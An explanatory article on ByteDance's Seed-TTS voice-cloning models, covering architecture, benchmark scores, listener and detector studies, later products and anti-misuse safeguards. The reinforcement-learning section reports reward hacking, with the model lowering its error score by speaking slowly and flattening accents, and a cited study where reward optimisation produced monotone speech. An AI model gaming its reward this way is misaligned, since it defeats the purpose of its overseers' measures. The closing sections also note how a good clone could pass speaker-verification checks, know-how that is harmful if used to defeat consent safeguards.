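# Seed-TTS and Seed LiveInterpret 2.0: ByteDance's voice-cloning speech models

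## How Seed-TTS turns a short recording into new speech

Seed-TTS is a family of text-to-speech (TTS) models from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance's Seed team described the models in a June 2024 technical report, *Seed-TTS* (Anastassiou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A user supplies a few seconds of someone talking and a text to read, and the system produces new speech in that person's voice. In ByteDance's own tests, listeners rated the results almost as highly as real recordings. The company published the method but did not release the weights, the learned numbers needed to run the models.

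Copying a voice used to take much more than a short recording. According to *NAUTILUS* (2020), a paper on an earlier cloning system, a TTS system usually needed dozens of hours of transcribed speech. Engineers could use less by further training, or fine-tuning, a model that already handled other speakers, but they had to do this for each new voice. In zero-shot voice cloning, as Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) define it in their survey *Voice Cloning*, the model takes a short clip as input and imitates the voice without fine-tuning. The Seed-TTS paper calls this in-context learning, after the way a text model picks up a task from an example in its prompt. The short recording is called the reference clip.

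Zero-shot systems existed before 2023, but their quality dropped sharply on voices outside the training data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, addressed this mostly by training on more data. Their Microsoft model, VALL-E, learned from 60,000 hours of English speech by more than 7,000 people, while earlier systems had used 600 hours or less. It could imitate a new voice from a three-second recording. Seed-TTS uses the same approach with much more data.

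### How researchers score a cloned voice

Three measures carry most of the evidence. Word error rate (WER) tests whether the speech contains the right words. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and the evaluators count the substituted words (S), the missing words (D) and the added words (I), then divide by the number of words in the intended text (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

One wrong word in a 50-word passage is a word error rate (WER) of 2%. The speech recogniser also makes mistakes, so even real human recordings rarely score zero over a large test set.

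Speaker similarity (SIM) tests whether the voice is the right one. A separate network converts each recording into a list of numbers, a sort of voice profile, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between two profiles *a* and *b*:

SIM = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Profiles that point in the same direction have a SIM score of 1, and unrelated ones score around 0. Azzuni and El Saddik caution that the score depends on which network makes the profiles, so SIM scores from papers that used different networks can't be compared. Anastassiou and colleagues used a version of WavLM-large fine-tuned to verify speakers' identities.

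The comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) is an average of ratings from human listeners. They hear the reference clip, then two samples in random order, and rate which sample is closer to the reference in voice and expressiveness on a scale from -2 to +2. A score of 0 means no preference, and the ByteDance team treats scores between -0.1 and +0.1 as insignificant.

### One sentence through four parts

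Suppose the reference clip is eight seconds of a woman describing her garden, and the text to speak is "The last bus leaves at nine." Seed-TTS produces that sentence in her voice using a speech tokenizer, a language model, a diffusion model and a vocoder, in that order.

The Seed-TTS tokenizer turns the clip into a sequence of speech tokens, because raw audio contains too much data for a language model to handle easily. VALL-E, which uses a similar step, starts with 24,000 samples a second, each with 65,536 possible values. Its tokenizer cuts that to 75 frames a second, with eight codes per frame, so our eight-second clip would come to 600 frames. ByteDance's researchers tried both discrete tokens (entries from a fixed table) and continuous ones (lists of real numbers) and found the tokenizer's design crucial to the whole system. In a company interview, ByteDance's *A Peek into the Technologies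 behind Seed-TTS* (2024), a team member singled out the frame rate and the kind of information each token carries. Neither document gives the frame rate or says which type of token the researchers chose.

Next comes the language model, an autoregressive transformer, which means that it generates a sequence one item at a time and conditions each item on everything before it. Its input is text plus the tokens from the clip, and its output is the tokens for the new sentence. Seed-TTS trains this part in much the same way as VALL-E, whose objective has the form

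p(s | x, c) = ∏ₜ p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, c, x)

where *x* is the text, *c* the tokens of the clip and *s* the tokens of the new speech. The model is simply continuing a recording. In training data the person who starts a sentence nearly always finishes it, so the likeliest continuation of the garden clip is more speech in the same voice and with similar rhythm and mood. No separate instruction about the speaker is necessary.

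These tokens are a rough sketch of the audio. A diffusion transformer adds the detail by starting from random noise and refining it, step by step, into a continuous representation that fits the tokens. In *DiTAR*, a later ByteDance paper, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that designers add this stage to restore detail that discrete tokens lose because of their limited bitrate. They also note that errors accumulate from one model to the next, which is a drawback of this design. For example, if the language model garbles "nine", the diffusion model will render the garbled word in high fidelity.

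The vocoder, which ByteDance trained separately, converts the finished representation into a waveform, and the woman from the garden announces the last bus.

### Training, and what the paper leaves out

ByteDance trained Seed-TTS in three stages based on those used for text models. Pre-training covers as many speakers and situations as possible. The data pairs text with speech tokens, and the training objective counts only errors on the speech tokens.

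Speaker fine-tuning improves a few chosen voices, and instruction fine-tuning then adds control over delivery. For speaker fine-tuning, Anastassiou and colleagues trained the base model further on 20 hours of recordings from five speakers, with one to ten hours from each. Listeners preferred the fine-tuned model to zero-shot cloning from a 20-second clip, with a CMOS of +0.37, although SIM rose only from 0.779 to 0.789. The fine-tuned model had picked up small habits, such as how a person pronounces the ends of sentences, that a short clip may not contain and that barely affect SIM. With instruction fine-tuning and an explicit emotion signal, accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.98 for surprised speech and from 0.37 to 1.0 for sad speech.

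The third stage, post-training, uses reinforcement learning, on which more below.

An outside team could not rebuild the model from this account, because the paper doesn't give the parameter count, the number of training hours or the sources of the recordings. It describes both the data and the model only as "orders of magnitude larger" than those of earlier speech systems. In the interview, ByteDance says that the industry used to work with hundreds or thousands of hours, occasionally tens of thousands, and that Seed-TTS used much more. Taken literally, two orders of magnitude more training data than VALL-E would be six million hours, or nearly 700 years of continuous talk. But the phrase may be loose, and there is no published figure to check it against. The DiTAR paper, which came from the same company eight months later, is much more specific. Its main model has 0.6 billion parameters,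 and its benchmark versions were trained on two public datasets of roughly 60,000 and 100,000 hours.

### Self-distillation and voice conversion

Speech tokens carry the words and rhythm of a recording, but also some of the speaker's timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable whatever the words. This is a problem for voice conversion, which aims to make a recording of speaker A sound as if speaker B had said the same words with the same delivery. If the tokens retain some of A's timbre, the output voice falls somewhere between A's and B's.

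Other researchers have tackled the leak with special network designs or training objectives. The ByteDance team manufactured training data instead, using Seed-TTS itself, which is why they call the method self-distillation. It goes like this:

1. Seed-TTS generates a sentence. Call it the original.
2. The researchers disturb the speaker information inside the diffusion model and generate the sentence again. The altered version has the same words and the same rhythm but a different timbre.
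3. They extract tokens from the altered version and feed them to the diffusion model, along with a separate timbre reference taken from the original.
4. They train the diffusion model to reproduce the original.

The tokens now always carry the wrong timbre, so the diffusion model can reduce its error only by ignoring that timbre and relying on the reference. To convert speaker A's recording into speaker B's voice, a user feeds in tokens from A's speech and a timbre reference from B. The language model isn't used, since A's recording already determines the words and the timing.

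Self-distillation raised speaker similarity (SIM) in voice conversion from 0.491 to 0.753 in English and from 0.636 to 0.791 in Mandarin. Word error rate (WER) fell slightly in both languages. In English it ended at 2.121%, about the same as the 2.143% of the recordings before conversion, so conversion did not make the speech less intelligible. Two open-source systems, HierSpeech++ and DiffVC, had much lower English SIM scores of 0.387 and 0.311, but this comparison is weaker evidence for the method because Seed-TTS had vastly more training data than either. The before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of self-distillation because the underlying system stays the same.

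*Seed-VC*, a separate voice-conversion project, took its name and the inspiration for its training scheme from this part of the Seed-TTS paper.

### Reinforcement learning and the over-careful voice

Pre-training teaches a model to produce likely speech, and likely speech is not always correct. Autoregressive models are prone to skipping or repeating words, particularly in tongue twisters and sentences full of repetition. For post-training the team used REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms. The model generates an utterance, a reward function scores it, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring utterances more probable. In its usual form the update follows

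(R − b) ∇ log p(s | x, c)

where *R* is the score and *b* a typical score for comparison. The speech recogniser and the speaker-profile network can supply *R* from outside, as judges, with no need to train them as well.

The main version of Seed-TTS used WER and SIM as rewards. Anastassiou and colleagues do not give the formula that combines them, but *SwanVoice* (2026), which describes a later cloning system, gives one for a similar pair. That formula averages exp(−WER), computed on phonetic units instead of words, with the cosine similarity. An utterance with 2% errors and a similarity of 0.76 would earn (0.98 + 0.76) / 2 = 0.87.

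Reinforcement learning reduced the word error rate (WER) from 7.585% to 6.423% on 400 deliberately hard sentences, and from 2.249% to 1.945% on the ordinary English test. Speaker similarity (SIM) rose by less than 0.01 on every test. Some improvement was expected because WER and SIM were the reward, so the listening test is better evidence. Listeners preferred the new version in 44.1% of comparisons and the version before reinforcement learning in 30.9%, a modest gain of 0.14 in comparative mean opinion score (CMOS).

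A second version used an emotion recogniser to compute its reward. Accuracy at producing angry speech from a short clip rose from 0.46 to 0.91, and accuracy for surprised speech rose from 0.13 to 0.82.

The team also ran into reward hacking, where a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Seed-TTS tended to lower its WER by speaking more slowly and clearly, which made it sound less natural. Even without reinforcement learning, the researchers had noticed that when the reference speaker had a strong accent, a low WER usually meant that the accent was weaker in the generated speech. Speech recognisers make fewer errors on standard speech, so a reward based on their output favours standard pronunciation. The researchers dealt with the reward hacking through "careful network tuning", which they do not explain.

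Later work suggests that the problem is general. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean TTS model on a reward built mainly from transcription accuracy. Its character error rate fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, the best of any system they tested, but its speech became monotone and its listener rating (an Elo score) fell from 1150 to 754, the worst. When they added speaker similarity to the reward, the model began producing utterances that never ended, and the error rate rose to 42.63%. Training on listeners' preferences worked better, and the rating reached 1190 after two rounds, each using 200 pairs of samples that listeners had compared. The study covered one model in one language, with 27 raters. ByteDance evidently got a similar mixture to work, so rewarding transcription accuracy and speaker similarity together can work, although neither measures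 intonation.

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt WER as a guide once speech is already clear. A recogniser transcribed 72% of the paper's clips from four commercial systems without error, and when two clips differed in WER, listeners chose the one with the lower WER no more often than chance. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, training on any single automatic quality score raised that score, but human ratings fell. An equal-weight mix of scores worked better.

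### The all-diffusion variant

The team built a second version of Seed-TTS without a language model. Its diffusion transformer takes the reference clip, the text and random noise, and turns the noise directly into the representation the vocoder uses.

A language model sets the length of each sound as it generates speech, but a diffusion model generates the whole utterance at once, so it needs the total length in advance. Earlier diffusion systems used a separate module to predict the duration of every phoneme (the individual sounds in words), which the ByteDance team found made speech less natural. Their variant receives only a total duration, such as 2.1 seconds for the sentence about the bus, and divides it among the sounds during generation. The researchers could have trained the model to estimate the total itself, but they chose to supply it so that users can change it.

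The table sets its scores beside those of the language-model version, before and after reinforcement learning, on the same test recordings.

| Version | English WER (%) | English SIM | Mandarin WER (%) | Mandarin SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.249 | 0.762 | 1.115 | 0.796 |
| Language model after reinforcement learning | 1.945 | 0.766 | 1.002 | 0.801 |
| All-diffusion | 1.733 | 0.790 | 1.178 | 0.809 |

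The all-diffusion variant has the highest speaker similarity in both English and Mandarin, and the lowest word error rate (WER) in English but not in Mandarin. These results aren't enough to conclude that it sounds better, because WER can miss differences in quality and the comparison includes no listening test.

It has a clear advantage in editing. To change "I like cat very much" into "I like dog very much", the user blanks out the audio containing "cat" and supplies the new text, and the model fills the gap in the same voice, guided by the audio on either side. To test this, the researchers blanked out growing shares of real recordings and had the model restore them from the transcript. With 60% of the audio missing, WER was 2.079%, no worse than with nothing missing, and similarity to the original recording fell only from 0.940 to 0.901. A user could replace more than half of what a person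 said in a recording and keep the voice largely intact.

Changing the total duration of the speech changes its pace. Older tools stretch or squeeze a recording evenly, which soon sounds odd. When given extra time, this model adds pauses where the text allows them or lengthens certain vowels, much as a person would. The word error rate stayed close to 2% at most settings and rose to about 3% at the highest speeds.

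The language-model version suits conversation better because it can stream. It produces tokens from left to right, so the later stages can start turning the first few into sound while the rest of the sentence is still being generated. The all-diffusion variant can't stream because it refines the beginning and end of an utterance together. A speech model built on a language model is also easier to join to a text model that generates the words to be spoken. In the 2024 interview, ByteDance predicted that the two approaches would merge, and DiTAR is an attempt to combine them. Its language model moves through the utterance in short patches, and a small diffusion transformer generates the audio detail of each patch before the next one begins.

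### The low-latency version

A chat assistant needs to reply without long pauses, but Seed-TTS was far larger than the TTS models companies were used to running. ByteDance made the diffusion stage causal for its products, so that it uses only earlier tokens and doesn't wait for later ones. It also trained this stage to finish in fewer refinement steps. For the language model, the engineers used standard efficiency techniques, such as storing the weights at lower numerical precision.

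The deployed model has 0.028 times the latency of the offline one and takes 0.132 times as long to generate each second of audio. Anastassiou and colleagues give only these ratios, not times in seconds. Both models had a WER of 1.518% and a SIM of 0.763. Listeners comparing them gave the faster one a CMOS of -0.02, well within the range the team counts as no difference.

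## How close the cloned speech comes to human speech

The abstract of *Seed-TTS* describes the model's output as "virtually indistinguishable from human speech". ByteDance's tests show that the clones were about as intelligible as real speakers and that listeners rated them about as highly, but they don't show that listeners were unable to tell the two apart.

### The test sets and the scores

ByteDance's researchers tested Seed-TTS on pairs of recordings, each pair by one speaker. They gave the model the first recording, 3 to 20 seconds long, as the reference clip and had it say the words of the second, so that they could compare the cloned speech with the real speaker saying the same sentence.

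For automatic scoring, the researchers took 1,000 English samples from Common Voice and 2,000 Mandarin samples from DiDiSpeech, both public collections. For the listening test, they took 100 samples in English and Mandarin from an in-house collection with many more accents, dialects, emotions and speaking styles. ByteDance released the automatic scoring set, now called Seed-TTS-Eval, but kept the listening test set private, citing copyright.

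The public test items use fairly plain sentences. In one example from EvalScope's *Seed-TTS-Eval*, a guide to running the test, the reference speaker says "We asked over twenty different people, and they all said it was his", and the model has to say "Get the trust fund to the bank early" in the same voice. EvalScope counts 1,088 English items and 2,020 Mandarin ones, slightly more than the paper's round numbers.

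The table compares Seed-TTS with human recordings. The middle row shows how much the vocoder, the last stage of Seed-TTS, changes a voice on its own. For that row, the researchers passed human recordings through the vocoder.

| Speech | English WER (%) | English SIM | Mandarin WER (%) | Mandarin SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.143 | 0.730 | 1.254 | 0.750 |
| Human, through the vocoder | 2.165 | 0.702 | 1.342 | 0.733 |
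| Seed-TTS | 2.249 | 0.762 | 1.115 | 0.796 |

On short, ordinary sentences, Seed-TTS is about as intelligible as a person. In English, the speech recogniser made about one more error per thousand words on Seed-TTS's speech than on human speech. In Mandarin, it made slightly fewer errors on the cloned speech.

### Why a clone can score above the real speaker

Seed-TTS scores higher on similarity (SIM) than the real speakers in both languages, because SIM compares each sample with the reference clip. The real speaker recorded the sample and the clip on different occasions, perhaps in a different mood or a noisier room, and the voice profile reflects some of that difference. Seed-TTS copies the clip's style and background along with the voice. A SIM above the human level therefore means that the clone is very close to one particular recording, which is not quite the same as being close to the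 person's voice in general.

The vocoder row suggests that this copying raises SIM by more than the 0.032 gap in English. Passing a real recording through the vocoder lowers its SIM by 0.028. Seed-TTS's speech goes through the same vocoder and presumably loses a similar amount, yet it still scores higher than the real recordings.

One way around the problem is to compare the clone with a different recording of the same speaker, as *RSE-TTS* (2026) does in one experiment. Another is to ask listeners. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings of 100 public figures to 1,290 people and asked whether both came from the same person. When the pair was two different real recordings of one speaker, 69% of answers were "same", compared with 59% when the second recording was a clone made with Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial system.

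Tang and Groh also compared these answers with the cosine similarities from 11 speech models. For all 11, a high similarity score was a weaker sign that listeners would hear one person when the speech was synthetic than when it was real. They did not test Seed-TTS or the fine-tuned WavLM that ByteDance used for SIM, so the size of the effect here is unknown. But their result is a good reason not to take 0.762 against 0.730 as evidence that Seed-TTS sounds more like the speaker than the speaker's own recordings do.

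### What the listening test measured

Seed-TTS had a CMOS of -0.07 in English and -0.08 in Mandarin against human recordings. Both scores slightly favour the humans but fall within the range that ByteDance treats as no difference. During early development, the team ran the same evaluation on several earlier models, including VALL-E, and all of them scored below -1. Seed-TTS's improvement over them is big for a scale that ends at -2, and only a very badly run test could produce it by accident.

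The listeners judged likeness to the clip and expressiveness but weren't asked which sample was real, so the test doesn't show whether they could tell the cloned speech from human speech. An average near zero could mean that they heard no difference, or that they heard a clear difference but their preferences split evenly. Because Seed-TTS copies the clip so closely, it may also have gained points for similarity that offset points lost on expressiveness.

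On the samples where Seed-TTS did worse, evaluators remarked that the real speech varied more from sentence to sentence, while the clone kept to the intonation of the reference clip. This suggests that at least some of them could hear what was different. Anastassiou and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model's intonation slightly flatter over long passages, and propose giving it several reference clips instead of one.

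*Seed-TTS* also doesn't report how many people took part in this test or give a confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether the score of -0.07 differs from zero by more than chance. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, which is plausible on a scale from -2 to +2, the 95% interval would run from about -0.27 to +0.13 with 100 independent ratings. With 1,000, it would run from about -0.13 to -0.01, which would indicate a small but real preference for human speech.

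### Strong accents and longer training

ByteDance also compared zero-shot cloning with the older approach of training on each speaker. The test used recordings of ten speakers. Seven had ordinary voices, and three "hard" ones had strong accents or very exaggerated styles, such as a high-pitched electronic chipmunk. Seed-TTS used one sentence from each speaker, about 15 seconds long. The older systems, based on a design called FastSpeech, trained on roughly five hours per speaker, or 1,200 times as much. Each system produced 30 utterances per speaker, and ten people judged them.

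On the ordinary voices, the judges preferred Seed-TTS for 47.9% of samples, which is a lead only if enough of the other comparisons were ties. The model had only 15 seconds of audio to copy from, yet the judges found its speech clearly more natural and expressive. The older systems did better on the hard voices. The researchers suggest that a 15-second clip may not contain the features that make an unusual speaker recognisable, and they expect longer clips and broader training data to help.

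The fine-tuned Seed-TTS model, which learned small speech habits that a short clip can miss, supports the same conclusion. Its CMOS lead of 0.37 over zero-shot cloning is about five times the gap between zero-shot cloning and the human recordings. The two tests used different speakers, so subtracting one number from the other doesn't show that the fine-tuned model beats real people.

Anastassiou and colleagues also report that Seed-TTS sings badly and sometimes misses subtle emotions or context. When the reference clip contains music or a lot of noise, the background sound in the new speech is often inconsistent, and the music may disappear altogether.

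### Training a speech recogniser on clones

Another ByteDance experiment used cloned speech to train a speech recogniser, rather than asking listeners to judge it. If cloned speech is as varied as human speech, it should be nearly as useful for this training.

The researchers used Seed-TTS to make a synthetic copy of the 960-hour training set of LibriSpeech, a public collection of read English. They used each recording once as a reference clip and had the model read a randomly chosen sentence from elsewhere in the set, without repeating any sentence. The copy had the same speakers and texts as the original, but paired them differently. The researchers then trained two identical speech recognisers, one on the copy and one on the original, and tested both on real speech.

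On the clean test recordings, the recogniser trained on cloned speech had a word error rate of 2.76%, against 2.45% for the one trained on human speech. On the harder recordings the gap was wider, at 7.58% against 5.98%. The researchers suspect that Seed-TTS removes background noise as it generates speech, so the cloned training data contained less noise.

This is good evidence that the clones preserve most of the variation in pronunciation that a recogniser needs. But a recogniser can learn well from speech that a person would find slightly off, so the result is only weak evidence that a clone would fool a listener.

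The team also plotted the voice profiles of real and cloned speech for 25 speakers and found that each speaker's two sets clustered together. The profiles came from a WavLM-based network like the one used for SIM, so any differences between voices that SIM fails to detect would also be missing from the plot.

### Seed-TTS-Eval two years on

Other developers soon adopted the public test set. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) calls it widely used and relies on it for the main comparison of a new model with others. Seed-TTS's average speaker similarity (SIM) score from 2024 still ranks second in that comparison.

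However, good systems now score much the same on this test. In *Iterate to Differentiate*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 open models on the Mandarin part, and some matched or beat the real recordings on the automatic measures. The standard deviation across models was only 0.64 percentage points for error rates and, after the researchers excluded one weak model, 1.51 for SIM scores multiplied by 100. Differences this small can come from mistakes by the recogniser or the profile network.

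Shen and colleagues then asked trained annotators to rate a sample of the speech. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.68 for SIM and 0.51 for the error rate, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations were weak for individual recordings. So the test set can still separate a poor system from a good one, but a lead of a few tenths of a point between two good systems doesn't mean much.

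To widen the gaps between the models' scores, the researchers gave each model its own output as the next reference clip and repeated this until they had ten generations. In the tenth generation, the best SIM was 46 out of 100 and the worst was 11, and two models had error rates above 40%. By then, the automatic scores agreed well with listeners' ratings of the same speech.

This is a clever test of robustness, but most users want to know how the first copy sounds. For judging the first copy, averaging over the generations left the correlation for SIM unchanged and slightly lowered the correlation for the error rate. The study covered only open models, so it is unknown how Seed-TTS would hold up after ten rounds.

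The leaderboard has other limitations. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) scored similarity with two different profile networks and found that they often ranked the systems differently. EvalScope reports only the error rate by default, because measuring similarity requires separate software. The Mandarin recordings last only 4 to 12 seconds, too short to reveal the flat intonation that ByteDance's own evaluators noticed in long passages.

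### Can people tell?

*Audio Turing Test* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether listeners judged synthetic speech to be human, which ByteDance's listening test did not do. In the study, 857 native Chinese speakers labelled clips from five families of TTS models, including Seed-TTS, as human, unclear or machine. A clip earned 1 point for "human", 0.5 for "unclear" and 0 for "machine".

Seed-TTS had the highest average, 0.417 (95% interval 0.398 to 0.438), followed by MiniMax-Speech with 0.387. GPT-4o came last with 0.138. Listeners chose "human" at most about 42% of the time, even for Seed-TTS. In their comments on the five systems, they mentioned abrupt intonation, long sentences read word by word without small pauses, and emotion that was flat or didn't fit the text.

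This is the most direct evidence against "indistinguishable", but it doesn't test cloning, because the Seed-TTS clips used four ready-made voices from ByteDance's commercial service, whose scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.47. The texts were also chosen to be difficult, with numbers, English words in Chinese sentences, classical poetry, and characters that have more than one pronunciation. The researchers kept only answers from listeners who had caught a deliberately flawed clip and recognised at least one of two human recordings, which selected for attentive listeners.

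The results table has no score for human recordings either, and we can't assume they would score 1. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners labelled real voices human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic AI ones. A second group, who heard the same recordings among voice clones, labelled them human only 62% of the time, probably because hearing convincing fakes made them doubt real voices too.

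Lavan and colleagues made the clones in that study with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, from about four minutes of speech per person. Listeners labelled 58% of the clones human, close to the 62% for real voices. In a repeat with new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The conditions favoured the clones, because listeners heard only one sentence in each voice, and the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings and regenerated clones with obvious faults.

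*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used ElevenLabs clones of 220 people without that kind of cleaning. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, only a little better than guessing. They did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a separate test that didn't mention AI, listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time.

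That is well above the 59% Tang and Groh found, but their listeners were much less willing to say that two real recordings came from the same person. In both studies, the clones scored somewhat below real recordings of the speaker.

Synthetic speech is harder to recognize in a phone call from a supposed relative or bank than in a listening test. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and participants did worse than chance at identifying AI voices. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current systems can imitate. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that people can't reliably detect synthetic speech by ear.

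Of these listener studies, only *Audio Turing Test* is known to have used Seed-TTS. The others show that commercial voice cloning can often fool people. Seed-TTS is unlikely to be much worse at this, but no public study has tested whether listeners can tell its zero-shot clones from real recordings.

### Can software tell?

*Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2024) appears to show how close Seed-TTS comes to human speech. Li and colleagues ran 11 detectors on synthetic audio from nine sources. The best detector averaged 90% accuracy, but only 60% on 600 clips labelled Seed-TTS. They suggested that ByteDance's more advanced model and private training data had produced more realistic speech.

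The label is probably wrong. The 600 clips came from the public repository for Seed-TTS-Eval, which Li and colleagues took to be a collection of Seed-TTS output. But *Seed-TTS* describes that test set as recordings of real people from Common Voice and DiDiSpeech. If the clips are those recordings, the study counted it as an error when a detector correctly called them real. *CoReLoop* (2026), which tests a newer detector, notes that the archived version of this benchmark in the evaluation suite Speech DF Arena omits the Seed-TTS clips, though it gives no reason.

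The results for other systems are more useful. The same detector reached 99% on speech from the open model xTTS but only 78% on speech from OpenAI's service. Another detector, AASIST, fell from 99.9% on material like its training data to 73% on recordings gathered from the internet. Even these figures may be too high. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 datasets and found that many drew their real speech from the same sources. A detector can therefore do well on a supposedly new dataset partly because it was trained on human speech from the same sources.

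Detectors can improve quickly when trained on a few examples. After Li and colleagues trained their best detector on just ten clips from OpenAI's service, its accuracy on that service rose from 78% to about 97%. It is unclear whether ten clips would be enough for Seed-TTS, because the Seed-TTS clips they used came from the same doubtful set.

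## What ByteDance withheld, what it sold and how it guards against misuse

ByteDance published a description of how Seed-TTS works and released its main test set. It withheld the code and weights, and sold access to the technology through its own services.

Other developers can use the released material to score and compare their own models, but not to clone voices. It includes one configuration for testing voice cloning and another for testing voice conversion, which assigns each recording a randomly chosen different speaker as its target voice. Developers can't rerun the Seed-TTS of June 2024, so they can't verify the scores ByteDance reported for it.

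*Seed-TTS* mentions the "potential for harmful social impacts if misused" and describes safeguards in ByteDance's products, but it doesn't give misuse as the reason for keeping the weights private. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a voice-cloning model from the company Inworld, does give misuse as the reason for withholding the weights, though Inworld released its training code. A company that sells access to a model also has business reasons to stop others from running it for free, so withholding weights is weak evidence of how much safety mattered.

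### The products, from 2024 to Seed TTS 3.0

ByteDance was already selling voice cloning when it published the paper describing how Seed-TTS works. In its June 2024 interview, the company said that some Seed-TTS technology had been in its consumer products "for some time" and that it was also selling the technology to outside customers. It named two services, the Doubao Speech Synthesis Model and the Doubao Voice Replication Model (Doubao is ByteDance's AI brand). A team member said that the basic results dated from 2023 and that the team had since worked on stability, delay and computing cost.

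ByteDance has since added several products. According to invideo (2026), a video service that offers ByteDance's audio models, Seed TTS 2.0 came out in October 2025 and lets users describe the emotion they want in ordinary language.

Seed Audio 1.0 followed in the summer of 2026. It generates whole scenes of up to two minutes, with dialogue, sound effects and music. DoNews' *火山引擎发布豆包音频生成模型1.0*, a machine-written news brief, dates the Chinese launch to 23 June and says developers needed an invitation. Invideo gives 20 July, which may be when the model reached customers abroad. Scenario's *Seed Audio 1.0 Multilingual*, a sales page from another company that offers the model, lists 20 languages and cloning from up to three audio clips.

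ByteDance's *Introducing Seed Audio 1.5* (30 November 2026) describes a version that extends the limit to six minutes and adds video dubbing in more than 30 languages. The dubbing is meant to keep the original speaker's voice, including breaths and laughter. The new version can also extract one character's voice from a mixed soundtrack. Sound editors will find that useful, but it could also turn a noisy public video into a clean reference clip for voice cloning.

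Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud-computing business, released Seed TTS 3.0 a day later, on 1 December. IT之家's *字节火山引擎推出新一代豆包语音合成模型 Seed TTS 3.0，三大能力全面升级* (2026) lists more than 1,000 ready-made voices, over 100 languages and 17 Chinese dialects. Users can put instructions to sigh or whisper, for example, in square brackets in the text. A voice cloned from recordings only in Mandarin can also speak other languages, such as Portuguese.

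The model costs 20 US dollars per million characters. Volcano Engine estimates that a minute of Chinese speech costs about 0.035 yuan, or half a US cent. At that rate, ten hours of narration would cost about three dollars.

Customers can choose between quick and premium cloning. 凤凰网's *火山引擎发布Seed TTS 3.0* (2026) reports that the quick version works from a short clip recorded casually on a phone, while the premium version is for brands, audiobook narrators and digital presenters. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed TTS 3.0 with more than 1,000 voices* (2026) adds that quick cloning needs only a few seconds of audio and includes processing to reduce background noise. Noisy clips were a weakness of the 2024 model. Both reports repeat the company's description without testing it. If it is accurate, almost any voice message would be good enough for cloning the speaker's voice.

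### Checking who is speaking

Because cloning a voice takes so little audio, preventing misuse depends heavily on whether the service checks whose voice it is. *Seed-TTS* describes "a multi-step verification method for spoken content and speaker timbre", meant to ensure that enrolment audio (the recording a customer submits for cloning) contains only an authorised user's voice.

The paper doesn't list the steps, but a service usually shows the user a sentence and records them reading it. A speech recogniser checks the words, which makes it hard to submit an old recording. A speaker-profile network then compares the reading with the voice the user wants to clone. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish cloning system, describes a similar live reading and speaker match for its professional clones.

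Asking users to read a set sentence aloud, and comparing that reading with the clip they upload, would stop someone from downloading an interview with an actor and uploading it as their own voice. They wouldn't have a recording of the actor reading the sentence, and if they read it themselves, the voices wouldn't match. A check on timbre could also catch a clip in which a second person is talking.

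It would work less well against someone who already has another cloning tool and can make the actor's voice read any sentence. The clone would say the correct words, and its timbre might pass too. Seed-TTS's clones scored higher on speaker similarity (SIM) to the reference clip than real recordings of the same speaker did. If the product uses a similar profile network, any threshold loose enough to admit the real speaker would probably admit a good clone. The service would need a separate detector for synthetic speech, and existing detectors are unreliable on systems they weren't trained on.

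The check also doesn't show whether speakers understand what they have agreed to. Someone tricked by a scammer into reading the sentence would pass. So would a voice actor who agreed to record one advertisement but whose client later uses the clone for another.

*Seed-TTS* reports no test of the check. Without knowing how often it accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one, a reader can't judge how well it prevents misuse.

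A check on one kind of cloning may not apply to another. *Alania-2* acknowledges that its instant clones have no live check, so the only protection is the user's statement that the speaker has consented. Inworld likewise asks users of its instant cloning to confirm that they have the rights to the voice. The launch reports for Seed TTS 3.0 don't specify what proof of consent its quick cloning requires. I expect any weakness to be there, because quick cloning is marketed as taking little effort.

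### Watermarks

ByteDance also watermarks what its products generate. *Seed-TTS* describes a mandatory scheme with watermarks at several levels, such as on the video background and in the content description. Viewers can see from these that a clip is synthetic, and platforms could use them to find and label copies.

Neither of these marks is in the audio, so both are lost when someone records the sound from a marked video or plays it over a phone line. A developer who buys speech through Volcano Engine gets audio with no video background to mark. The paper gives the two marks only as examples, so the scheme may also include an inaudible mark in the audio, but the paper doesn't describe one or report how well any of the marks survive editing.

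Even a durable audio watermark would do little for the victim of a scam call, who has no software to detect it. It would be more useful afterwards, to an investigator trying to identify which service produced a recording.

### What Chinese law requires

Chinese law requires some safeguards. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects a person's voice under the same rules as their likeness, which generally require consent. Under the deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, a company offering software that edits faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent.

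This clause requires the company to remind users about consent, but not to verify it. A tick-box prompt might therefore be enough, and a check on timbre exceeds the requirement.

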